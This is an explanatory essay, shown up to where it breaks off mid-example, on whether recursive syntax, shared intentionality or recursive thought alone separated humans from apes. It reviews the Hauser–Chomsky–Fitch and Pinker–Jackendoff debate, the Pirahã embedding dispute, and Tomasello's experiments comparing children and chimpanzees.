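# Did language, shared intentionality or recursion alone separate humans from apes?

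## What separates humans from apes, and what would count as a threshold

Theories of human cognitive uniqueness are attempts to explain why humans live so differently from the other great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). Researchers usually call these other species "apes" and exclude humans from the term. According to several of the theories, one mental ability, such as grammar or the sharing of attention, made possible everything else humans have done. Other researchers deny that any single ability had so large an effect.

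*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Gorillas had branched off more than 10 million years ago, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. Percentages of genetic difference do not measure how different two minds are, and the familiar figure of one or two per cent covers only the stretches of DNA that line up. The original chimpanzee genome paper put it at 1.23 per cent, while *MUMmer4* (2018), a paper on software for aligning genomes, put it at 1.93 per cent. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either does not line up with another or does not match it one to one, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align.

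Human and ape minds also overlap a good deal. Laland and Seed (2021), in their review *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, report that wild chimpanzees have tool kits of about 20 types of tool and use up to five of them for a single goal. In experiments, apes have passed up a modest reward to take a tool that would get them a better one later. The psychologist Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, reports that apes understand the goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge of others, and keep track of their own uncertainty. Minds do not fossilise, so researchers infer from living species that an ability shared by humans and apes was most probably present in their last common ancestor, as *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) explains. They therefore look for what changed on the human side after the split, including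 any shared ability that became much stronger in humans.

Laland and Seed point out that the size and range of the human population lie far outside the usual pattern for vertebrates, that humans control vast flows of energy and matter, and that no other animal's technology comes near theirs. The brain is the obvious place to look for an explanation. A human brain has three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and three times the neurons, but this difference in size does not show whether the extra tissue houses one new mechanism or does more of what ape brains already do.

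Some people argue by analogy that if one small addition to an ape-like mind was enough to produce human civilisation, one small addition to a machine might increase its power just as abruptly. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, also think the question can help identify the mechanisms that artificial intelligence would need. They favour steady growth in information capacity over a single addition, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, a news item on their paper, compares that growth to the gains that AI developers often get from larger systems.

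### Three claims in the word "threshold"

A threshold capacity would be a mental ability that apes lack, that is either fully present or absent, and that explains most of human power. Evidence that an ability meets one of these criteria is easily mistaken for evidence that it meets all three.

Claiming that a capacity is unique to humans means claiming that apes lack it, and an absence is hard to establish. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, insist that nobody can seriously make such a claim without a substantial body of data on other animals. They give the example of categorical perception, the tendency to hear a continuous range of sounds as a few sharp classes, so that a sound is either "ba" or "pa". Researchers took it for a special human adaptation to speech until others found it in chinchillas, macaques and birds. A failed test is also weak evidence that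 an ape lacks a capacity because, as Laland and Seed note, every test draws on several abilities at once. An ape may fail through poor attention, clumsy hands or lack of interest.

The uniqueness claim compares humans only with apes. Vocal imitation satisfies it because humans are the only primates that imitate sounds, although seals do too, according to the entry on uniquely human cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Seals have no technology, which is a reason not to infer anything about power from uniqueness. A unique capacity also need not be inborn or shared by all humans. For example, according to the same entry, only humans have exact number, but it depends on cultural tools such as number words, so not every human group has it.

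The all-or-none claim is that the capacity cannot exist in part or arrive by degrees. A wide gap between living species is not enough to support it. Hauser and colleagues separate the question of whether humans and chimpanzees differ in kind today from the question of how that difference evolved, since it could have evolved gradually through intermediate forms that no longer exist. Laland and Seed similarly remark that human ancestors would have looked less exceptional before the other hominins, the species on the human side of the split, died out. A defender of the all-or-none claim has to explain what about the capacity itself makes a partial version impossible.

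The power claim is that the capacity gave humans their technology, culture and dominance. Supporting this causal claim requires tracing the fairly long path from the ability to those results. A lone human with all the usual human mental abilities is not especially powerful. Laland and Seed cite lost European explorers who failed to survive because they lacked the local people's knowledge of how to live there. A capacity might also be necessary for technology yet explain only a small part of it.

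Only some of these claims hold for reading. The uniqueness claim holds because no ape can read. The all-or-none claim fails because a child first learns a few letters, then sounds out short words, and reads with ease only after years of practice. The power claim also fails, at least as an account of how humans first gained their advantage over apes, because people had spread over most of the world and had fire, boats and farming before anyone wrote a sentence.

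Changing the example slightly gives the other combinations. Suppose reading were only the insight that a mark can stand for a thing, and that this insight came all at once, with no earlier stages. Suppose also that chimpanzees could have it without living any differently, and that humans owed their technology to something else. Then only the all-or-none claim would be true. Now suppose instead that chimpanzees could slowly make out road signs, that children progressed gradually from that level to novels, and that writing had given humans their technology. Then only the power claim would be true, and how well humans read, rather than the fact that they can read at all, would explain their technology.

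### The terms of the debate

Recursion means applying a procedure to its own output. Hauser and colleagues illustrate it with the frame "Mary thinks that …". Putting "It is raining" into the frame gives a new sentence, "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go into another frame to give "John says that Mary thinks that it is raining". Because this step can always be repeated, there is no longest sentence, much as there is no largest whole number, although breath and memory limit what a speaker can actually say.

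Hierarchical structure is the organisation of a sequence into units within units. The phrase "old men and women" has one word order but two possible structures, because "old" may describe only the men or both the men and the women. Hierarchy does not require recursion. A postal address places a house in a street, the street in a town and the town in a country, but no street contains another street. Finding layers in an animal's song or in the way it prepares food is therefore not enough to show recursion.

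Compositionality means that the meaning of a combination depends on its parts and on how they are combined, which is why "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events. Compositionality is nontrivial when one part modifies the meaning of another. "Small elephant" is an example because "small" here means small for an elephant, whereas a "grey elephant" is just something that is both grey and an elephant.

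Two of the terms, joint attention and theory of mind, describe ways of relating to other minds. In joint attention, two individuals attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is doing so with them. A one-year-old and her father do this when she points at a dog, turns to him and sees him look from the dog to her and smile. Two strangers who happen to be watching the same dog do not meet the definition. Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to represent what others see, want, know or believe. A girl who moves her brother's chocolate while he is out of the room uses it when she expects him to look where he left it. Theory of mind can exist without joint attention, because an animal could be good at working out what a rival can see and have no wish to share anything with that rival.

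A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values) that engineers train to predict text. Given "The cat sat on the", a trained model assigns a high probability to "mat" and almost none to "of". Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models matter to a debate about apes because nobody writes the rules of grammar into them, so any grammar they display must come from the training text and the network's general design.

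### Six accounts of the difference

- The recursive-syntax account, in the version of Hauser and colleagues, holds that recursion is the only uniquely human part of the language faculty; Chomsky's own theory traces it to an operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set of them.
- The shared-intentionality account, which Tomasello has done most to develop, holds that only humans have both the ability and the wish to share attention, goals and knowledge as a "we", with common ground (what each knows that both know) to build on.
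- On the recursive-thought account, the power to nest one thing inside another belongs to human thinking in general, and language is just one of the places where people use it.
- Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, argues that many distinctively human ways of thinking are "cognitive gadgets", which children acquire from other people much as they acquire reading, her model case.
- Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the difference to information capacity: human minds can store more information, and pass more of it per unit of time among systems such as memory, attention and learning.
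- Laland and Seed defend convergence, the view that several capacities, none of them decisive alone, strengthened one another during each child's development, over cultural history and in the course of evolution.

Syntax, shared intentionality and recursive thought are the candidates for a threshold capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi call theories of this type "silver bullet" hypotheses. The label fits some of them only loosely, because a person can hold that recursion or shared intentionality is uniquely human without accepting the other two claims. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello argues that the human difference lies in how people coordinate their minds, not in better mindreading. Hauser and colleagues treat gradual evolution as a separate question. They also suggest that recursion may have evolved for something other than communication, perhaps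 number or navigation, so the syntax and recursive-thought accounts are closer than their names suggest.

The other three accounts disagree with different parts of the threshold idea. Heyes can accept that apes lack the gadgets, but on her view children learn them from others, and what people learn can come in stages. Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the all-or-none claim, although they think that enough differences of degree produce differences in kind. Laland and Seed deny the power claim for any single trait, but they allow that joint attention and language could have been "game changers" that greatly improved the rest of human cognition, which brings them closer to the threshold theorists than their general position suggests.

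## The case for recursive syntax

The syntax account is more exact about its mechanism than the other five. Hauser and colleagues began by distinguishing two senses of "language", because linguists and biologists had been using the word for different things. The faculty of language in the broad sense includes a sensory-motor system for producing and perceiving speech or signs, a conceptual-intentional system that supplies meanings, and a computational system that links the two. It excludes memory, breathing and other things that are necessary but not sufficient for language. The faculty in the narrow sense is the computational system alone.

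Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed that the narrow faculty of language, the part unique to humans, contains only recursion and whatever connects it to sound and meaning. The rest of the broad faculty would then differ between humans and other animals in quantity rather than kind. They contrasted this with the older views that all of language has counterparts in animal communication and that language as a whole is a complex human adaptation comparable to the vertebrate eye. They called their proposal tentative and asked other researchers to test it.

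Hauser and colleagues singled out recursion mainly because of a property of language they call discrete infinity. Sentences are built from whole units, so a sentence can have six words or seven but not six and a half, and there is no longest sentence. No known animal communication system has this property, and they doubted that minor changes to mechanisms humans share with other animals could produce it.

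Hauser and colleagues saw a similar gap in counting. Chimpanzees needed thousands of trials, and often years, to learn the numerals up to nine, and each new numeral took them as long as the one before. A child who has mastered "one", "two" and "three" soon grasps how the whole list works and learns the rest. Hauser and colleagues concede that the comparison may be unfair. Children usually learn to recite the list before they know what the words mean, while trainers taught the apes the meaning of one numeral at a time.

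### Merge

Chomsky later developed the idea with the computer scientist Robert Berwick, notably in their book *Why Only Us* (2016). In their version Merge, the set-forming operation, builds every sentence on its own. In symbols:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

If we leave out tense and some other details, "Sue read old letters" takes three steps.

1. Merge(old, letters) = {old, letters}
2. Merge(read, {old, letters}) = {read, {old, letters}}
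3. Merge(Sue, {read, {old, letters}}) = {Sue, {read, {old, letters}}}

Step 2 is recursive because Merge applies to something that Merge has already made. The brackets show that "old" belongs with "letters" and that both belong with "read", but they do not show word order, because {old, letters} and {letters, old} are the same set. On this theory, speakers settle the order only when they pronounce the sentence, so a speaker of Japanese, which puts the verb last, could build a set of the same shape.

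Frames like "Mary thinks that …" let even a small vocabulary produce an unlimited number of sentences. Adding "Tom thinks that" or "Ann thinks that" to the front of "it rained" makes two new sentences. Doing the same to each of those makes four more, and the tenth round adds 1,024, still using only six different words. By contrast, a fixed name-verb-name pattern with ten names and ten verbs allows only 1,000 sentences.

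The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Ray Jackendoff point out in *The faculty of language: what's special about it?* (2005) that unlimited length does not prove recursion. A device that repeats a step could print "Tom thinks that Ann thinks that …" for ever, because it never has to return to anything it left unfinished. "The letter that the girl wrote arrived" is harder because the speaker has to break off the main sentence after "letter", complete another clause, and then resume the main sentence. Even for the simpler sentence about Tom and Ann, a repeating device would match only the string of words, not the grouping that a listener needs to work out who thinks what.

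Berwick and Chomsky hold that Merge served thought first and that speech came later. One of their arguments concerns questions such as "Which letters did Sue read?" Here "which letters" is understood as the object of "read", so on their analysis Merge has placed it in two positions, although the speaker pronounces it only at the front. This saves the speaker effort but leaves the listener to find the gap. They infer that the system suits efficient computation better than it suits communication. The inference is not very secure, because saving speakers effort also helps communication.

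*The Evolution of the Language Faculty*, Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky's reply to Pinker and Jackendoff, points to present uses of recursion that need no listener, such as planning and problem solving. People can think of a hole in a tree in a glade by a stream, and go on placing one location inside another. The reply also cites the biologists Salvador Luria, who doubted that communication would have created much selective pressure for a system like language, and François Jacob, who stressed language's power to create possible worlds in the mind. None of this shows when recursion originated, and the reply warns that a trait's present use is a poor guide to its past function. It also quotes Chomsky calling stories about the original advantage of language, including stories about thought, "equally pointless".

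### The exchange of 2005

Pinker and Jackendoff objected mainly to the word "only". They argued that much of language is special to humans but does not involve recursion. Speech sounds combine into syllables, and syllables into longer rhythmic units, without limit, yet no syllable contains another full syllable. Languages also mark case, as English does with "he" and "him", and agreement, as in "she walks" but "they walk". A case marker cannot contain another case marker, and an article cannot contain another article.

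Words were another of Pinker and Jackendoff's examples. An ordinary speaker knows about 50,000, which they put at more than 100 times the number in the most extravagant claims for language-trained apes. Children also seem to expect everyone to know the same words, though they don't expect this of other facts. In an experiment by Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson, one speaker called an unfamiliar object a "mep" while a second speaker was out of earshot. When the second speaker then asked about a "jop", children took her to mean a different object, presumably because they assumed she already knew the word "mep". They made no such assumption when the first speaker had instead stated a fact about the object, such as "my sister gave it to me".

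Fitch and colleagues answered that most of these examples belonged to the broad faculty and so did not bear on their hypothesis. They now defined the narrow faculty as whatever is both unique to humans and unique to language, and said it might turn out to be empty. This definition excludes much of the sound system, because music or birdsong has something similar. It also excludes word learning, because parrots and dogs can link arbitrary sounds to things, and vocal imitation, because seals and songbirds can do it too.

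The reply defends the hypothesis but weakens it. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005), in *The nature of the language faculty and its implications for evolution*, objected that evolution makes new traits by modifying old ones, so hardly any trait would qualify for the narrow faculty if any resemblance to something else ruled it out. They also noted that, within a single paragraph, recursion went from being the whole of the narrow faculty to a significant piece of it, and then to the least it must include. Their objection about songbirds matters most for a comparison with apes. Song learning in sparrows evolved separately, so it has no bearing on whether vocal learning arose in human ancestors after the split from chimpanzees. Several things besides recursion appear to have changed in the human line after that split, which makes it hard to defend the claim that only recursion did.

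Jackendoff and Pinker then applied the strict test to recursion itself. They printed a display of small crosses, which viewers group into pairs, the pairs into clusters, the clusters into squares and the squares into larger arrays, with no limit in principle. If vision is recursive, recursion is not unique to language. Their example leaves open whether it is unique to humans, since they did not claim that animals see the display this way, and they agreed that no other known animal communication system has nested structure of unlimited depth. A defender of recursive syntax could stop tying recursion to language and still hold that it is unique to humans, but that would mean adopting the recursive-thought account.

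Jackendoff and Pinker also questioned whether language has a separate computational core. In "Sara slept the whole afternoon away", the verb "slept" takes a phrase that it normally does not. Speakers know thousands of such patterns, some completely fixed and others with open slots, and Jackendoff and Pinker found no clear boundary between these patterns, single words and general rules. They proposed that speakers combine stored pieces by filling the slots, an operation that may occur throughout perception and thought. The stored pieces would then be the parts peculiar to language, and no single new operation would explain the difference between humans and apes.

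### A language without embedding?

Pirahã is spoken by a few hundred people along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã*, the linguist Daniel Everett (2005) claimed that the language has no embedding, which means it never places one clause or phrase inside another of the same kind. He attributed this, and the lack of number and colour words, to a cultural rule that people talk only about things within their immediate experience. In Pinker and Jackendoff's summary of his findings, speakers put separate clauses side by side where English would nest them, as if English speakers said "The man caught a fish. That man left" and never "The man who caught a fish left".

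In *Pirahã Exceptionality*, Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) re-examined Everett's earlier grammar of Pirahã. They found no evidence that the language lacks embedded clauses and argued from word order and meaning that it has them. They accepted some gaps, including a ban on stacking possessors as English does in "Tom's brother's house", but replied that languages spoken in very different cultures have similar restrictions. Everett had declared that his 2005 article superseded his earlier statements, but they answered that his new examples looked much like his old ones and that he had not explained away the old evidence for embedding.

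A corpus seemed a better way to settle the matter than rival readings of the same grammar. In *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (2016), Richard Futrell and colleagues searched a collection of transcribed Pirahã speech and found no unambiguous case of a sentence or noun phrase embedded in another. This result favours Everett. He and Steven Piantadosi, a proponent of the rival information-capacity account, were both on the team, but the team made the corpus public so that others could check the analysis. The result doesn't rule out embedding in sentences that linguists can analyse in more than one way, and a limited sample can lack a rare construction that the grammar allows.

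The two sides also meant different things by recursion. Everett (2009) treated embedding as a special case of it. Nevins and colleagues, in a passage Everett quotes in a later reply, explained that Hauser and colleagues had counted all phrase structure as recursive. They reasoned that if Pirahã had only a non-recursive Merge, none of its sentences could be longer than two words. By that standard, "Sue read old letters" is recursive even though no clause in it contains another clause. Everett's finding, if correct, would therefore not count against Merge. Everett complained that this defence makes the theory untestable.

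He has a point, at least about evidence from Pirahã sentences. A speaker with separate rules for making noun phrases, verb phrases and sentences could build "Sue read old letters" without applying any rule to its own output. A speaker who had only Merge would need recursion to build the same sentence. We cannot tell from the sentence alone which kind of mind produced it, so the claim that all phrase structure is recursive rests on the theory that one rule builds every phrase. Self-embedding is stronger evidence, because no fixed series of different rules, each used once, can produce it to unlimited depth.

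Even if Pirahã has no embedding, its speakers may be capable of it. Fitch and colleagues compare the case to languages with only three vowels, whose speakers nobody assumes are unable to master ten. They say a Pirahã child who grew up with Portuguese would learn it as easily as any other child. There would be evidence against the capacity only if Pirahã children failed to acquire embedding from a language that has it.

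Pinker and Jackendoff observe that Pirahã has words, a sound system and sentences, and still differs in kind from anything found in animals. If Everett is right that it lacks embedding, a community can have a fully human language without nesting clauses in speech. Fitch and colleagues take this, if anything, as a further reason to doubt that recursion evolved for communication.

### Where this leaves the three claims

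Proponents of the account all accept some version of the claim that recursion is unique to humans, but their versions differ. Hauser and colleagues allowed that animals might have recursion limited to a single function, such as navigation, and that humans might have evolved the ability to use it for other purposes. If apes could nest places but not signals, the claim that they lack recursion entirely would be false, but this weaker version could still be true. Fitch and colleagues said that finding chimpanzees able to process recursive strings would threaten their hypothesis.

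The 2002 hypothesis does not depend on the all-or-none claim, since it left open whether the human difference evolved gradually, but Berwick and Chomsky's account does. They argue that an operation either can take its own output as input or cannot, so a halfway version would not be Merge. Even if Merge has no halfway form, that alone would not rule out a gradual build-up of the brain systems that run it.

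The 2002 paper credits recursion with the open-ended expressiveness of language, but not with human technology or dominance. Berwick and Chomsky go further and connect Merge with the symbolic objects that early modern humans left behind. If Merge mattered first for thought, they need to show that people planned or invented better because they could nest their thoughts, and not because they had more words, better memories or more to learn from one another. The Pirahã case makes this harder to show. If a community can do without embedding in speech, embedding must contribute to human achievement mostly through thought, where it is much harder to observe.

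## The case for shared intentionality

Chomsky looks for the human difference within the individual mind, whereas Tomasello looks for it in what people do together. In 1993, Tomasello and his colleagues traced human culture to the way people understand each other's intentions. Experiments then showed that some other primates understand goals and perceptions better than this theory had assumed, although none of them live as humans do. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) therefore revised the theory in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, concluding that humans must be adapted for sharing intentions as well as understanding them.

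On this theory, a chimpanzee can tell that another chimpanzee sees a fig and wants it, but the two never form a joint goal. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) adapt their definition of cooperation toward a joint goal from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The partners commit to the goal, take roles that fit together, and are willing to help each other with them. Two people carrying a table upstairs meet the definition. If one puts her end down halfway and leaves, the other will object, because she owed him her help.

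Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, says that apes lack a sense of obligation to their partners. Young children protest when a partner breaks a commitment, and they often apologise when they break one themselves. Apes do not become unusually upset when a partner stops cooperating, and they do not treat the partner any differently after they quit themselves.

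Chimpanzee hunting looks like a counterexample. Christophe Boesch and his colleagues described hunts in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast in which one chimpanzee drove a monkey through the trees while others blocked its escape and another moved ahead to ambush it. Tomasello and Moll reply that each hunter may simply take whichever position around the monkey is still open. The monkey ends up surrounded either way, so it is hard to tell from watching a hunt which account is right, and the evidence for the theory comes mostly from experiments.

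### Common ground

Tomasello and Moll use an example of pointing to show why people need common ground (what each knows that both know). A stranger in a hardware store catches your eye and points to a bucket. You see the bucket but have no idea what he means. If a friend who is helping you look for a bucket makes the same gesture, it means "here is one". If the two of you have been looking for things made of a certain plastic, the gesture means the bucket is made of that plastic. Pointing gives only a direction, and the rest of the meaning comes from what you and your friend both know you are doing.

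It would not be enough for the stranger to know what you want. Suppose he overheard you ask an assistant for a bucket, but you did not notice him. You both know that you need a bucket, but you do not know that he knows, so his gesture may puzzle you until you guess that he was listening.

Infants already interpret a pointing gesture in light of what they have been doing with the person who points. In an experiment by Kristin Liebal and colleagues, which Tomasello and Moll describe, 18-month-olds tidied toys into a basket with an adult. When the adult pointed to a ring, the infants put it in the basket. Infants who had instead been stacking rings on a post with the adult responded to the same gesture by putting the ring on the post. When an adult who had not taken part in the tidying came in and pointed to the ring, the infants did not put it away.

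Apes do badly on a test in which an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and a helper points to the right one. In the studies that Tomasello and Moll review, apes often looked where the helper pointed but then chose at random. Chimpanzees did much better when a human reached for the container and failed to get it, even though the arm was in nearly the same position as when pointing. A failed reach shows what the human wants, but to make use of a point, the ape has to realise that the human wants it to know where the food is. Other researchers blame some of these failures on how apes live and how experimenters test them.

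### How the skills develop

Tomasello and colleagues describe two strands in a child's development. Both children and apes come to understand that others have goals, but only children also have a strong wish to share feelings, experiences and activities. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll, Pueschel and colleagues, 2021) explains that, according to the theory, the distinctively human kind of interaction begins between nine and twelve months, when infants start to attend to objects with other people and join in simple collaboration.

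At about a year, infants begin to point, sometimes just so that an adult will look at something with them. Ulf Liszkowski and his colleagues found that infants were dissatisfied if the adult looked at the event they pointed to without sharing their interest, or smiled at them and ignored it. Some one-year-olds can also swap roles. After an adult held out a basket for them to put a toy in, they held out the basket to her and looked at her face. By 14 months, infants can follow a point to a hidden toy. Three-year-olds tell someone who plays a game differently that he is doing it wrong. At about four, children understand that a person can have a false belief.

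Joint attention also seems to help infants learn what other people know. In another experiment that Tomasello and Moll report, infants explored two toys with an adult and a third toy while she was away. She came back and excitedly asked for one of the toys without showing which. Fourteen-month-olds gave her the toy that was new to her if they had explored the other two with her, but they could not tell which was new to her if they had only watched her play with those two. Tomasello and Moll infer that children must share attention before they can understand differences in perspective.

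Researchers disagree about when and why this development begins. Moll and colleagues contrast Tomasello's theory with the view that humans relate to others in a special way from birth, and that later skills develop continuously from those first exchanges. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a newer hypothesis, by Kliesch, that human infants attend closely to their caregivers because they cannot yet move around, whereas young chimpanzees can explore alone. If Kliesch is right, some of the difference in social attention may come from slow motor development rather than a special adaptation for sharing. Heyes argues that children learn even mindreading from other people.

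### Two steps in evolution

Tomasello proposes that shared intentionality evolved in two steps. In the first, early humans came to depend on one another for finding food and raising children. Individuals who worked well with a partner did better, so humans evolved the skills and motives for joint intentionality, the "we" of two partners engaged in a task. In the second, people extended this "we" to the whole group, including members they had never worked with. This collective intentionality brought group loyalty, conformity, shame and norms that apply to everyone. For example, two hunters who agree to split a carcass have a joint commitment. If their group has a rule that hunters always split a carcass, a third person can tell them off for breaking it.

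Governments, religions and sciences did not need another biological change. Tomasello and Moll point out that large institutions appeared after people had begun to farm and live in cities, and hardly anyone thinks a genetic change caused that. People used the same cooperative skills that toddlers have, but with strangers, in larger groups and over longer periods. Shared intentionality therefore appeared long before much of the power it is supposed to explain.

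*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* objects that natural selection cannot look ahead, so the benefits of cooperation to humans today do not explain why the motive evolved in humans but not in chimpanzees. Tomasello's main answer is dependence on partners for food. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, he has more recently accepted a role for cooperative breeding, in which others help the mother care for her young. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy had argued that infants raised this way needed to be good at engaging several adults.

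### Language and accumulated culture

On this theory, language is a product of shared intentionality. An adult who says "cup" at the table could mean the cup, its colour or the drink inside it, and a child can only work out which if she knows what the two of them are doing. *Social interaction, languaging and the operational conditions for the emergence of observing* quotes Tomasello calling this nonlinguistic understanding "logically primary". Pointing and mime can work without words, and infants use them to request things, to inform people and to share an interest, while apes gesture almost entirely to request. People who already understood one another in this way could develop conventional words if learners copied the sounds closely, since nothing about a cup suggests the word for it.

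Tomasello and Moll argue that once children begin to learn language, misunderstandings and requests for clarification teach them that other people think differently, which helps them understand false beliefs. Language is therefore important in the theory, but children need joint attention before they can learn it.

Infants point before they can talk, which shows that some sharing of attention does not depend on grammar. This is a problem for the view that syntax made shared attention possible, but it does not show that shared attention produced syntax. Knowing which letter someone is talking about helps a child understand "the letter that the girl wrote arrived", but it does not tell her how to group the words. Tomasello answers that children learn grammar from patterns in the speech they hear, so his account of language also depends on whether they can learn it that way.

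Tomasello and his colleagues call the build-up of improvements over generations the ratchet effect, after the device that turns one way and does not slip back. Each generation has to keep what earlier ones invented before it can add anything. Tomasello and Moll think humans manage this because they copy the details of an action as well as its result, because adults teach, and because children want to be like the people around them. Norms also help, since people correct those who do things differently. They think a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have a mind not very different from an ape's.

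Nobody can test that prediction, but it shows how much of human intelligence they attribute to taking part in a culture. They describe the path from shared intentionality to technology in more detail than Berwick and Chomsky describe the path from Merge. Their account is better at explaining how people preserve an invention than how someone thinks of it.

### One set of tests for apes and children

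If larger brains simply made humans better at everything, young children should outperform apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, predicted instead that children would have an advantage only on the social ones. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all living in sanctuaries or care centres, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as its container moved and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The percentages of correct responses were:

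| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These scores are good evidence against a uniform human advantage at that age, but the size of the social gap depends heavily on one task. Social learning made up a third of the social score, yet it consisted of just three trials in which the subject watched someone solve a problem and then tried it. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

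Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall but differed on individual ones. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. Children did better on the other three tasks about causes, such as using a rattle to tell which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

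The battery's social scores are less direct evidence for shared intentionality than they appear, because no task tested whether the subject could form a joint goal. Apes did worse than children at following gaze and recognising intentions, abilities they should have under the theory. They did as well as children at gesturing to get a hidden reward, which the theory predicts because such a gesture is a request. The children had also been talking for about a year, so the scores do not distinguish whether social skill had helped them learn language or language had improved their social skill. Humans ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children, although Herrmann and colleagues found that the children were shyer than the apes during testing.

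### What happens when a partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested joint goals more directly. They studied 32 children, half aged 18 months and half 24 months, and three young human-raised chimpanzees. Each worked with an adult human on four tasks that needed two participants. Two tasks had a reward, such as a toy or food inside a tube that opened only when both partners pulled. The other two were games, such as bouncing an object on a small trampoline. Partway through, the adult stopped for 15 seconds and did not respond to the child or chimpanzee.

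Every child gestured to the adult at least once, for example by pointing to the part of the apparatus he was supposed to operate. The children communicated with him in about 60 per cent of the interruptions at 18 months and 64 per cent at 24 months. The chimpanzees faced 22 interruptions. In 11 they mostly tried to do the task alone, in eight they lost interest or played with the apparatus, and in three they waited. They never made a recognisable attempt to bring the adult back.

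The chimpanzees had coordinated quite well with the adult to get food, but they had no interest in the trampoline. By contrast, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put a toy back into the apparatus, as if they wanted to do the task again. It is more surprising that the chimpanzees did not signal to the adult because, in another study, the same three animals had asked humans for help when they could not open a container, by handing them things or taking their hand.

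The researchers tested only three chimpanzees and could not reliably code where the animals were looking, so they may have missed subtler signals. Warneken and colleagues also admit that the children may have seen the adult as a "social tool" that had stopped working rather than as a partner with a shared goal.

They also applied their standard for communication somewhat unevenly. They counted a child pushing the adult towards the apparatus as communication. Yet when a chimpanzee in an earlier experiment took his partner's arm and led her to the apparatus, they called this physical pulling and not communication. The children's result does not depend on how such contact is classified, because all of the children also gestured, but the broader claim that chimpanzees do not try to re-engage a partner does. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* has since reported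 that apes resume interrupted activities with a partner.

### Missing ability or missing motivation

An ape might fail to share a goal because it cannot represent a shared goal or because it does not want to share one. Tomasello's theory includes both explanations, and his experiments do not all support the same one. In a study he describes, chimpanzees reliably pointed out a hidden tool when a human would use it to get them a reward, but not when the human would keep the reward. Children pointed in both cases. The chimpanzees could evidently show someone where the tool was, so they lacked the motivation to help. A lack of motivation may also explain the trampoline result, perhaps only for that game, since Tomasello notes that chimpanzees and bonobos in another study did play some cooperative games with humans.

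When an ape ignores a human pointing to food, lack of motivation is a poor explanation, because the ape wants the food. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello suggests that apes cannot easily form the nested thought "he intends that I know where the food is". Alternatively, an ape might be able to form the thought but not expect help, because apes rarely inform one another of anything.

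It is hard to argue that the motivation to share intentions is all-or-none. Bonobos may share food a little more readily than other apes when they give up little by doing so, and an animal could easily be somewhat more cooperative than a bonobo but less so than a child. The ability to share intentions is a better candidate for an all-or-none difference because common ground, strictly defined, requires one mind to represent what another knows about the first. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a critical review of the theory, quotes Tomasello as calling this recursive mindreading the basic ability behind all joint and collective intentionality.

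An animal might manage one level of nesting and fail at the next. Tomasello and colleagues wrote in 2005 that children's skills develop gradually over the first 14 months. Moll and colleagues call it a theory of rapid emergence, but a rapid change can still pass through intermediate stages.

Motivation and ability may also build on each other. An infant who enjoys sharing attention practices it every day, so a moderately stronger wish to share could, over a childhood, produce a skill that apes never develop. In that case, shared intentionality could be unique to humans and explain much of their power even though it evolved gradually.

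## The case for recursive and symbolic thought

Berwick and Chomsky's theory and Tomasello's both rely on nested thought. In the recursive-thought account, nested thought itself separated humans from apes, but psychologists disagree about what form it took. Different psychologists have proposed that humans imagine scenes within scenes, reason about relations between relations, or compress patterns into short mental programs.

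### Scenes within scenes, minds within minds

Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, treat memory for particular events as part of a wider faculty, mental time travel, which also lets people imagine and plan for particular future events. Remembering last year's picnic and planning next year's both require constructing a scene that is not in front of you. They reason that a memory system can benefit an animal only through what it contributes to future survival. A habit prepares an animal for situations like those it has met before, whereas someone who can picture a single event can rearrange its parts into one that has never happened.

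One imagined scene can contain another. On Monday, a woman might picture herself on Friday, standing outside a full restaurant and wishing she had booked on Wednesday. The Friday she imagines includes a thought about Wednesday. Corballis thought people use the same ability to think about what others think, and he argued that recursion in language came from recursion in thought.

"Ann thinks that Ben wants Carl to believe that the shop is shut" is an example with three minds. It builds up from the inside:

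1. The shop is shut.
2. Carl believes that the shop is shut.
3. Ben wants Carl to believe that the shop is shut.
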